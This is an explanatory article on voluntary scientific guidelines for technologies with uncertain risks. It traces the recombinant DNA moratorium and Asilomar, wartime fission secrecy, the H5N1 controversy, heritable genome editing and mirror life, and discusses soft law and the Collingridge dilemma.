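# Voluntary professional guidelines for technologies with uncertain risks

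## What voluntary professional guidelines are

A voluntary professional guideline is a rule on conduct or precautions that members of a field write for themselves and are not legally required to follow. Scientists have turned to such rules most visibly when a new technique looked dangerous and nobody could yet measure the danger. The standard example is recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1974, leading biologists in the field called for a halt to some of their own experiments. In February 1975, researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of the work, issued stricter rules of its own. Sundaram (2023) notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that people in nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI have since invoked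 an "Asilomar moment" for their own fields.

Guidelines differ from other rules in who writes them and what happens to people who ignore them. A legislature writes a law, and the state can punish anyone who breaks it. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that in 1970 government safety standards were mandatory in three main areas of research: work with radioactive materials, tumour-causing viruses and human subjects. In other areas, scientists mostly decided for themselves how to run their laboratories, and in 1974 nobody needed a licence to splice genes. A professional licence is closer to law than to a guideline, since a doctor who loses one may no longer practise.

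A company's internal policy is also voluntary, but it covers only the company that wrote it, and that company can change it on its own. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of the seven AI principles that Google's chief executive announced in June 2018. Those principles placed no duty on Google's competitors.

A guideline can be hard to distinguish from a legal rule. Congress never enacted the NIH Guidelines of 1976, yet a federal agency could enforce them against researchers it funded, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained. A biologist in a private company could ignore them, but a university biologist who did so would put any federal grant at risk.

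### Kinds of guideline

Containment rules cover the equipment, rooms and organisms that people use for risky work. For example, the recommendations from the 1975 Asilomar meeting allowed most experiments to go ahead with barriers suited to the estimated risk.

Conduct rules cover what practitioners owe other people, whatever they are working on. Medicine has had the Hippocratic Oath for centuries. In AI, a 2017 conference, also at Asilomar, agreed on 23 principles, including that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, began asking authors to describe the ethical and social consequences of their work in their submissions.

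Limits on publication restrict who learns of a result. In 1939, a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data, as Time magazine recalled in *Doomsday*.

Some of these kinds of guidelines are easier to check than others. A visitor can see whether a laboratory has the right safety cabinet, and anyone who reads the journals can see a breach of a publication limit, though by then the breach cannot be undone. Conduct rules are the hardest to check. Marchant complains that the language of such texts is often too general for anyone to measure compliance.

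### The recombinant DNA case, 1972 to 1976

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut DNA with enzymes, join the fragments to DNA from another species, and put the result into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. They feared this could make harmless bacteria dangerous by giving them antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or genes that cause cancer. The main events took a little over four years.

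- Early 1972: Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, called off a plan to put genes from SV40 into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that can make human cells in culture malignant. Microbiologists who heard of the plan in mid-1971 had urged Berg to drop it.
- June 1973: Scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids heard that they could now join DNA from very different sources. A majority voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The co-chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll (1973), wrote the letter and suggested a study committee.
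- July 1974: That committee, with Berg in the chair, asked scientists throughout the world to put off certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards.
- February 1975: The Asilomar meeting drew 155 participants, 21 of them from the press, by the count of Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Most agreed that the bulk of the research could proceed with adequate containment.
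- June 1976: NIH (1976) announced its Guidelines, which bound its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The agency noted that the Asilomar recommendations would have permitted research under less strict conditions.

Other guidelines of this sort pass through much the same steps. Someone raises an alarm, and the field may pause. A group drafts rules that match precautions to its best guess at the risk of each type of work. Funders, journals or governments adopt the rules, and somebody revises them as evidence comes in. Meanwhile, individual researchers may or may not comply. The steps don't always happen in this order. When an NIH committee produced draft guidelines in the summer of 1975, most of the critics who wrote in thought them too lax, and the committee revised them before anyone had adopted them.

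### Why a field acts before the evidence is in

Nobody had come to harm when Berg's committee made its appeal in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Berg and his ten colleagues conceded that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result of the appeal. A milder letter in 1973 had also met an objection. Its draft called certain hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous", and one reader thought this too strong because there was no way of knowing whether they were. The version printed in the journal *Science* included an admission that no hazard had yet been established.

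The best reason to act anyway was that the accident they feared would be irreversible. *E. coli* lives in the human intestine and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A dangerous gene might therefore spread from a laboratory strain into bacterial populations from which no one could remove it. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) points out that this argument doesn't require a high probability of disaster. Someone can expect the research to prove safe and still want protection against the small chance that it won't.

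The people doing the work were also the first to see how fast it was spreading. According to Time, Berg was shocked to learn that some scientists requesting plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria) were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up two years earlier. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist who signed the 1974 letter, recalled that most newcomers to the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual procedures to avoid infecting themselves.

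Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the participants also had a stake in seeing the science move forward and in not leaving others to set its rules. This self-interest doesn't discredit the precautions, but it is a reason to look closely at which risks researchers in a field choose to discuss.

Some scientists thought caution would hold back research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history of the period, quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told an earlier Asilomar meeting in January 1973 that safety measures would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. Black thought researchers who believed in the mission of fighting cancer should accept some risk. The scientists disagreed about how likely an accident was and how bad it would be, and nobody had the data to settle either question.

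Biologists are now making the same argument about a danger that is much further off. Many biological molecules come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, and mirror life would be an organism built from the reverse of the forms that natural life uses. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that it remains hypothetical. Even so, after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing its creation unless research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. Some of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that they know of no scientist still pursuing the goal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, as a medium-term measure. This is encouraging, but it's a fairly easy test of restraint, because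 mirror bacteria are probably decades away and few of the signatories have had to give up an experiment they could otherwise run soon.

### The Collingridge dilemma and soft law

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem behind these cases. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his view that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. The car was one of his examples. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that would later justify doing so.

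The Collingridge dilemma is that attempts to control a technology fail both early, when too little is known about it, and late. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, attributes the late failure largely to politics, because by then people and institutions have arranged themselves around the technology, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct change.

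Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies that perform tolerably even when the planners have made a mistake, and favouring "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where people can find an error and reverse it easily. He also recommended making experts less dogmatic. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

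Soft law looks attractive when a technology's risks are uncertain. Marchant, a legal scholar at Arizona State University, defines it as instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. It includes professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and the principles of single companies. People can adopt and revise these instruments without formal rulemaking, try several at once, and apply them across borders. Soft law is corrigible, in Collingridge's terms, because a field that has misjudged a risk can correct a guideline in months, while amending a statute might take years.

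Marchant still calls it a second-best solution. Compliance is optional, so less conscientious people can ignore the guidelines, and an organisation can sign up to look responsible without changing anything. Insurers, research funders and journals can partly enforce guidelines by making compliance a condition of cover, funding or publication. This does not address the dogmatism of experts, which a guideline may worsen if experts draft it alone. It also does little about the late half of the dilemma, because if a technology becomes profitable enough, the people expected to follow the rule gain by dropping it. Berg similarly doubted that the Asilomar model would work for newer disputes, because they often involve commercial interests and ethical conflicts that were largely absent from the recombinant DNA debate in 1975.

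Soft law can also lead to hard law. In 2019 Marchant thought it safe to say that no comprehensive regulation of AI would arrive for some time, barring a disaster. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, though no such disaster had occurred. BIICL, a London institute for international and comparative law, traces the Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group drew up in 2019.

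### Three meanings of success

People who call a voluntary guideline a success may mean that researchers followed it, that it reduced harm, or that it prevented regulation. The recombinant DNA case was more successful by some of these measures than by others.

The record on compliance is good. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the 1974 pause. Both helped lead the effort, so they are not neutral witnesses, and Sundaram sensibly adds that their claim is true as far as anyone can know. Grace found that researchers also widely followed the later guidelines, including those in companies that had no formal obligation to do so.

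Whether the precautions prevented harm is harder to judge. By 1995 scientists had run millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health. But they also accepted that the people who had seen no risk were right. The precautions can't have prevented much harm if the danger was close to non-existent, as Grace also concludes.

Grace suggests that how much the precautions would have helped against a real danger depends on how much harm one escape could do. If organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and safety procedures halve the chance, the procedures halve the problem when the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but delay the outcome by about a month when it can destroy civilisation. Whether or not the precautions would have worked, the guidelines forced basic safety training on researchers who had arrived without any.

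Berg and Singer count the avoidance of restrictive national legislation among the achievements, though the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily imposed its own ban and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. Keeping legislators out was plainly a success for the scientists, but it benefited everyone else only if the law would have been worse than the guideline, and people still disagree about that. Berg believed the scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. *Taking responsibility*, a critique the Center for Genetics and Society published for the fiftieth anniversary, argues nearly the opposite, that self-government may have protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust.

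## Pausing experiments and withholding results

Scientists who think their own work may be dangerous can pause it, or they can continue and not publish the results. A pause, called a moratorium if the field agrees on it, delays the discovery, while withholding results is meant to limit who else learns of a discovery already made. Physicists withheld papers in 1940, biologists paused experiments in 1974, and influenza researchers faced both choices in 2012.

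### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

The pause goes back to a talk given three years earlier by Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory, who described the planned SV40 experiment during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. In DNA Learning Center's *Outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg*, Berg recalls that Robert Pollack, who taught the course, thought the experiment outrageously dangerous and told her so. Pollack then telephoned Berg. The Center for Genetics and Society quotes Pollack as fearing "a real disaster" if one of the viruses in use turned out to cause cancer in people.

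Accounts differ on how Berg responded to the call. According to Time, he listened politely and saw no reason for alarm, but Berg told Discover that he was annoyed and told Pollack to go to hell. He at first thought the experiment was safe, and he had some evidence for this. Laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and early batches of oral polio vaccine had accidentally contained it with no apparent harm. This was decent evidence about the virus, but it didn't show what the virus's genes might do inside a gut bacterium.

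Berg then consulted Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, and other colleagues who knew the work. Berg still thought it highly unlikely that the bacteria would spread their new genes. But he says in DNA Learning Center's *Reaction to outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg* that he concluded he could not promise zero risk. Hardly any experiment could meet that standard, so failing to meet it is a good reason to stop only when the feared outcome is very bad and the experiment can wait.

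So far, one laboratory had postponed one experiment. Few people could use Berg's technique because it required sophisticated biochemistry. At the Gordon Conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method, and the risks became a concern for the whole field. Attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and their vote led to Berg's committee.

Berg chose the members largely by telephoning people he knew. He told Discover that he contacted James Watson, David Baltimore, Norton Zinder and Daniel Nathans, "key people in the field", and that they met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One of Pollack's colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor told Web of Stories that the motive was that "we wanted to seem like good guys."

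In a letter published in July 1974, the committee asked scientists to defer putting genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins into bacteria that did not already carry them. It also asked them to defer joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to carriers that can copy themselves. For experiments joining other animal DNA to bacterial carriers, it asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. Some scientists wanted a much broader pause, on all work with carriers able to multiply in bacteria that live in people, until a group with no stake in the research had judged it.

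The committee probably kept the list short because its members weren't very frightened. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Berg's admission in 2015 that they thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though nobody could say the risk was zero. The short list also had practical advantages, whether or not the committee intended them. It left most laboratories plenty of interesting work, and readers could easily tell from a paper whether someone had used a tumour virus.

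The committee said the pause could end once the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. Neither condition was precise, and scientists could have argued for years over whether they had met them. But the committee also called for an international meeting early in 1975 to review the evidence, which in practice set a date for reconsidering the pause. At that meeting, held at Asilomar about seven months after the letter, the participants replaced most of the pause with containment rules. Without the meeting, scientists who wanted to resume would have had to decide for themselves when the hazards were well enough understood.

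Everyone observed the pause, even though Watson, one of the signatories, soon changed his mind about the whole effort. Grace notes that the pause slowed promising research and probably contributed nothing to the science.

### Fission research, 1939 to 1940

The physicists of 1939 feared an enemy rather than an accident. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. A pause would not have helped, because he wanted to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could work, but he wanted to keep the results out of journals so that the Germans couldn't read them.

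As early as 1935, Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reports that leading British physicists received his advice coolly. They thought the chain reaction he had in mind was unworkable, which it was, and they found secrecy alien to science. Szilard predicted that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late, which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

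In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, these could split further nuclei in a self-sustaining reaction, but nobody yet knew whether any were released. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi explains that the possibility was remote, perhaps 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unproven possibility, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

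On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was the most likely to make the same discovery. Szilard said that he might send a cable later if the Americans agreed on restrictions, but he sent none for weeks, so Joliot's group assumed that he had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same and had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible, was still unpublished.

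At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted the secret could be kept. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined.

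Joliot refused in early April. Weart gives several reasons, and most of them were sensible from where Joliot stood:

- He believed in open science and the international fellowship of scientists.
- As far as his group knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community had thought up the plan, and nobody senior had endorsed it.
- If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power.
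- Private copies circulating in four countries would probably reach Germany anyway.

His group had also seen an American news release that seemed to give the discovery away but actually concerned a different, harmless effect. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, blames a letter that one group had sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined.

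Fermi and Szilard had referred their dispute to the dean, George Pegram, who decided that the Columbia papers should be published too. According to Szilard, Pegram decided this partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi thought the results had leaked because a physicist in Illinois knew them, but Szilard had told the physicist in confidence. On 22 April the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Within weeks, physicists in Britain and Germany had written to their governments about uranium.

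Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. He may overstate how close it came, because German physicists already understood why the neutron count mattered. But only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between them might have kept the count secret for some months.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, which was still neutral, scientists mostly kept publishing. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He recognized that this was a lot to ask of people who had not yet established their reputations, and he suggested compensating them with money. The government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy, though an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor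 themselves.

The most famous withheld result is Fermi's finding, in the spring of 1940, that carbon in the form of graphite absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but agreed when Pegram made the same request. Weart suggests that withholding the result might have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and relied instead on heavy water, of which they never had enough.

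Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. The German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any that Fermi considered. A German physicist had detected the boron within months, and the army rejected graphite in 1942 because it saw no practical way to get a purer supply. The Americans succeeded because they came across an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Fermi's 1940 figure was so favourable almost certainly because of an experimental error. Publication might have made German physicists suspect impurities sooner, but it would not have given them pure graphite. The secrecy was still reasonable given what Szilard knew in 1940, though it probably made much less difference than people have claimed.

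A more dangerous paper reached Szilard in May 1940. Louis Turner of Princeton had worked out that a reactor should produce a new element, plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. Turner agreed to delay publication. But in June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process without recognizing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organising a review through the National Research Council. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about June. Journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about, and he circulated them to a small committee and told the editors which to hold. Breit promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. No law required this, but within a few weeks the committee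 controlled what American physicists published on fission.

The fall of France is the obvious reason Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed a year earlier. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months before. Breit's plan was also easier to run than Szilard's. Nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office, so Breit needed the cooperation of a few editors rather than a promise from every physicist. Authors also still received credit for their discoveries. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes two papers on the discovery of plutonium that reached the *Physical Review* in early 1941 and appeared in April 1946. Two of their authors shared the Nobel Prize in 1951.

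### The H5N1 dispute, 2011 to 2014

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed many of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could spread between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had similar results. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

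This was dual-use research, meaning the results could help people prepare for a pandemic or start one. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed the papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish them without the details needed to repeat the work, and that approved researchers get the full versions, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes the request as unprecedented for publicly funded results that scientists had already submitted. The board's chair said the likely harm from publishing outweighed the benefits, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

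In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* gives its exact scope. The signatories would do no research leading to H5N1 viruses "that are more transmissible in mammals", and no experiments with live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 work could continue. The board's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea together with Fouchier and Kawaoka, partly on the model of the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.)

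Berg told New Hampshire Public Radio that he saw "an amazing similarity" to his own experience, though other leading figures from the 1970s disagreed. One difference is that Berg's committee asked people to stop before anyone was known to have done the most worrying experiments, whereas the flu researchers paused after they had finished theirs and written them up. Their pause could prevent further viruses of this kind, but not the two results that had caused the alarm.

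The attempt to cut details from the papers failed within months. Nobody had a workable way to get those details to the researchers who needed them while keeping them from everyone else. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and dropped its objection, and by June both papers had been published in full. Breit's committee had a much easier task because it held papers back from all but a few physicists, in a country preparing for war, whereas the biosecurity board wanted to inform flu laboratories around the world and still keep the details secret.

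The pause lasted six times as long as planned. Nature News' *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw* reports that experts at a later meeting agreed to end it only when funders and regulators had settled the safety conditions for the work. The same meeting led to a public relations campaign about the benefits of the research, which suggests that the flu researchers may already have made up their minds about it. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* reports that on 23 January 2013 the signatories, now 40, declared the pause over in countries that had dealt with the biosafety issues. So the people who wanted to do the experiments decided whether governments had met the condition. Fouchier said in MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* that all 40 agreed the benefits outweighed the risks, but that question was still unsettled according to an editorial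 in *Nature*.

The US government evidently did too. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when health officials adopted a review process for such projects. This pause covered more viruses than the researchers' own and lasted three times as long, and the scientists affected could not end it.

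### Heritable genome editing and mirror life

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that any children, and their descendants, inherit the change. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. The organisers did not call this a moratorium, and laboratory research on embryos could continue.

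In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child followed in 2019. Several scientists abroad had known something about his plans, but the public found out only after the twins' birth. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Almost every specialist condemned what he had done, so the norm had wide support. But a single team with a widely available tool and willing patients could still break it. The 2015 statement also had not specified who would decide whether society had reached a consensus.

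The next proposals were firmer. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on clinical use. They wanted governments to commit to a fixed period, perhaps five years, instead of an open-ended condition. After that, each country could decide for itself under agreed procedures. In May 2025, three organizations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members mostly develop treatments that patients do not pass on to their children, so a ban would restrict little of their work and could protect them from a damaging scandal.

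In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. Some of them had worked towards creating it before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The scientists feared that mirror bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that natural predators might not keep them in check. As quoted in WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), they hold that nobody should make mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This applies even to organisms with built-in safeguards. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants to create mirror life, and because the restriction has no scheduled end, it is closer to a ban than a pause.

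Other institutions soon responded to the warning. After the Asilomar meeting of February 2025, scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and later in Manchester. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. The US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life is growing. It also observed, in a passage quoted by BBC Science Focus, that laboratories have already built several of the basic parts.

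Unlike Szilard, the scientists who issued the 2024 warning published a long technical report on the danger and invited people to find mistakes in it. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* defends this openness, arguing that secrecy would fail because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and that it would make rival countries suspicious. Openness also advertises the idea to anyone who might want to misuse it. But WHO puts the capability at least a decade away and expects it to require large investments, so a lone researcher could not soon do what He Jiankui did.

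Scientists have yet to agree where the restriction should begin. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and WHO says that chemists could probably make enough of them without mirror bacteria. Laboratories would therefore lose very little by giving up the bacteria. The mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, is a harder case. WHO reports that some scientists regard it as a red line, but stopping there would mean giving up work that laboratories might want to do.

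### The cases side by side

| Case | Scope | What would end it | Who had to cooperate | Could others detect a breach? | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment | Better evaluation of the hazards or adequate barriers; in practice, a scheduled meeting | A small but fast-growing field | Usually, once someone published | No known breach |
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Results on neutrons from fission | Certainty that publication would do no harm | Laboratories in four countries, but mainly two groups | Yes, at once, but too late | Collapsed when Joliot refused |
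| Fission review, 1940–46 | Papers of possible military use | A later decision to publish | A few American journal editors and their authors | Yes, in print | Near complete once in place |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Key details of two papers | No set condition | Two teams and two journals | Yes, in print | The board withdrew its request; both papers appeared in full |
| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | Work making the virus more transmissible in mammals | 60 days at first, then agreed safety conditions | 39 signatories, including both main teams | Partly, through funders and publications | No known breach |
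| US funding pause, 2014–17 | Funding for certain work on three kinds of virus | A new federal review policy | One government and the scientists it funded | Yes, for federal grants | Binding on new grants, voluntary for others |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Safety and broad consensus; later proposals set 5 or 10 years | Many clinics and laboratories worldwide | Often only after a birth | One team is known to have broken it |
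| Mirror life, since 2024 | Creating mirror organisms; earlier steps in dispute | Compelling evidence of safety | Few able to try now, more later | Uncertain | Untested |

Pauses may well hold when few people must agree, the list of paused experiments is short and the end is in sight, but the eight cases in this table are too few to establish this. The 1974 and 2012 pauses had all three features, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Both were also meant to last months rather than years. Other conditions changed too, most obviously between 1939 and 1940, when the physicists, the subject and the journal stayed much the same but the war came far closer.

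These are also the cases people remember, and many requests for a pause fail. AI Impacts describes a dispute among astronomers who search for extraterrestrial life, some of whom asked colleagues to stop sending messages into space until there had been a wider discussion. The field never agreed on rules. A 2023 letter asked for a pause in frontier AI development, but none had happened by the end of that year. A fair estimate of how often such requests succeed would have to count these failures, and nobody seems to have compiled a list.

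"No known breach" is weaker evidence of compliance in some rows than in others. A biologist in 1974 had good reason to publish a successful experiment, and colleagues would have noticed. Someone who secretly edits embryos or builds a dangerous virus may not want to publish, so the absence of a known breach is much less reassuring in those cases. Breaches also differ in how much damage they can do. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and specialists could restate their norm afterwards. If the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria is right, a single breach could make any later agreement useless.

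## Who drafts the guidelines and what they leave out

The committee that called for the 1974 pause left it to an international meeting to decide how the work could safely resume, which gave the meeting's organisers considerable power over the answer. The five organisers were Paul Berg, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. All were biologists, and three had signed the call for the pause.

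### How the 1975 meeting reached a text

Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later that year, reconstructed the meeting from its tapes and interviews with participants. He reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Berg asked for suggestions but settled the invitation list himself. About 90 of those invited were American, and another 60 came from twelve other countries. Berg and his colleagues wanted scientists who were doing recombinant DNA work or considering it, along with experts on the hazards. Most participants therefore stood to lose something from strict rules. Janet Mertz, whose talk at Cold Spring Harbor had started the controversy, was not invited. Reporters could attend if they filed nothing until the meeting was over.

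The organisers had asked three working groups for draft recommendations. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, brought a long and cautious report that most participants could not absorb in the time they had. Aaron Shatkin's group, on animal viruses, misunderstood the schedule and wrote its report after dinner the night before the opening. The group thought existing precautions for tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis, added a page saying that the work should wait for safer carriers of DNA. The group issued a more cautious version a day later. Donald Brown's group, on DNA from animals and other complex organisms, dismayed researchers whose experiments it had placed in the highest hazard class.

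Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of Novick's panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little. Many of the drafters weren't experts on the central question of whether an altered gut bacterium could spread among people, though critics of Asilomar usually complain that it left everything to experts. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, also regretted that there were no ecologists "with a global point of view".

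Public policy had little place in the programme before Wednesday, the last evening. Dworkin (1978), in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting*, recalls that people who raised it earlier were out of order or got no answer. That evening, Dworkin and two other lawyers spoke for twenty minutes each. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, discussed ethics and the scientist's social responsibility. Alexander Capron told the scientists that the public would insist on a say through government and the law. Dworkin told them that they might be liable if their work injured anyone, and that federal workplace-safety officials might claim authority over their laboratories. He advised them to err towards regulating themselves too much if they wanted to keep outsiders out.

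Lawyers would have found all this elementary, but it shocked the scientists. Several of the drafters told Dworkin the next day that the session had strongly affected their statement. Dworkin is not a neutral judge of his own talk, but Grace found that many others shared this view. Some of the statement's caution may therefore have come from fear of lawsuits and regulators rather than any new judgement about bacteria.

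The organisers worked through most of the night on a draft. Grace reports that they had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus and intended to present the text as their own. Participants received the draft, about 2,500 words long, at 8.30 on Thursday morning and had until noon to consider it. Someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he preferred something more informal. Then Brenner, one of the organisers, suggested testing opinion on a single proposition, that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority raised their hands, and further votes followed.

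Amendments came from the floor so quickly that Dworkin could barely write them down. People who asked for something to be repeated or discussed more fully were told that time was short and that the language did not have to be perfect because this was not a "legal" document. One man protested that the statement had "prostituted" his working group's report.

Berg asked for a vote on the whole statement as a provisional one. Stanley Cohen said he could not support something without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Watson had already called for ending the pause without the kind of restrictions Novick's group wanted. Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become legislation, and complained that the organisers were railroading the group. The objections were mostly that the rules were too strict, too lasting or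 too hastily written, and the scientists most opposed to the research had stayed away.

The organisers then rewrote the statement to reflect the votes and later written comments. They cut a section that the meeting had not discussed, and gave the National Academy of Sciences an outline of how somebody might monitor compliance. Some participants disliked how far the final version had moved from the one they had supported. But the day after the conference, an NIH committee had already adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, although the text had supposedly needed no careful wording because it was not a legal document.

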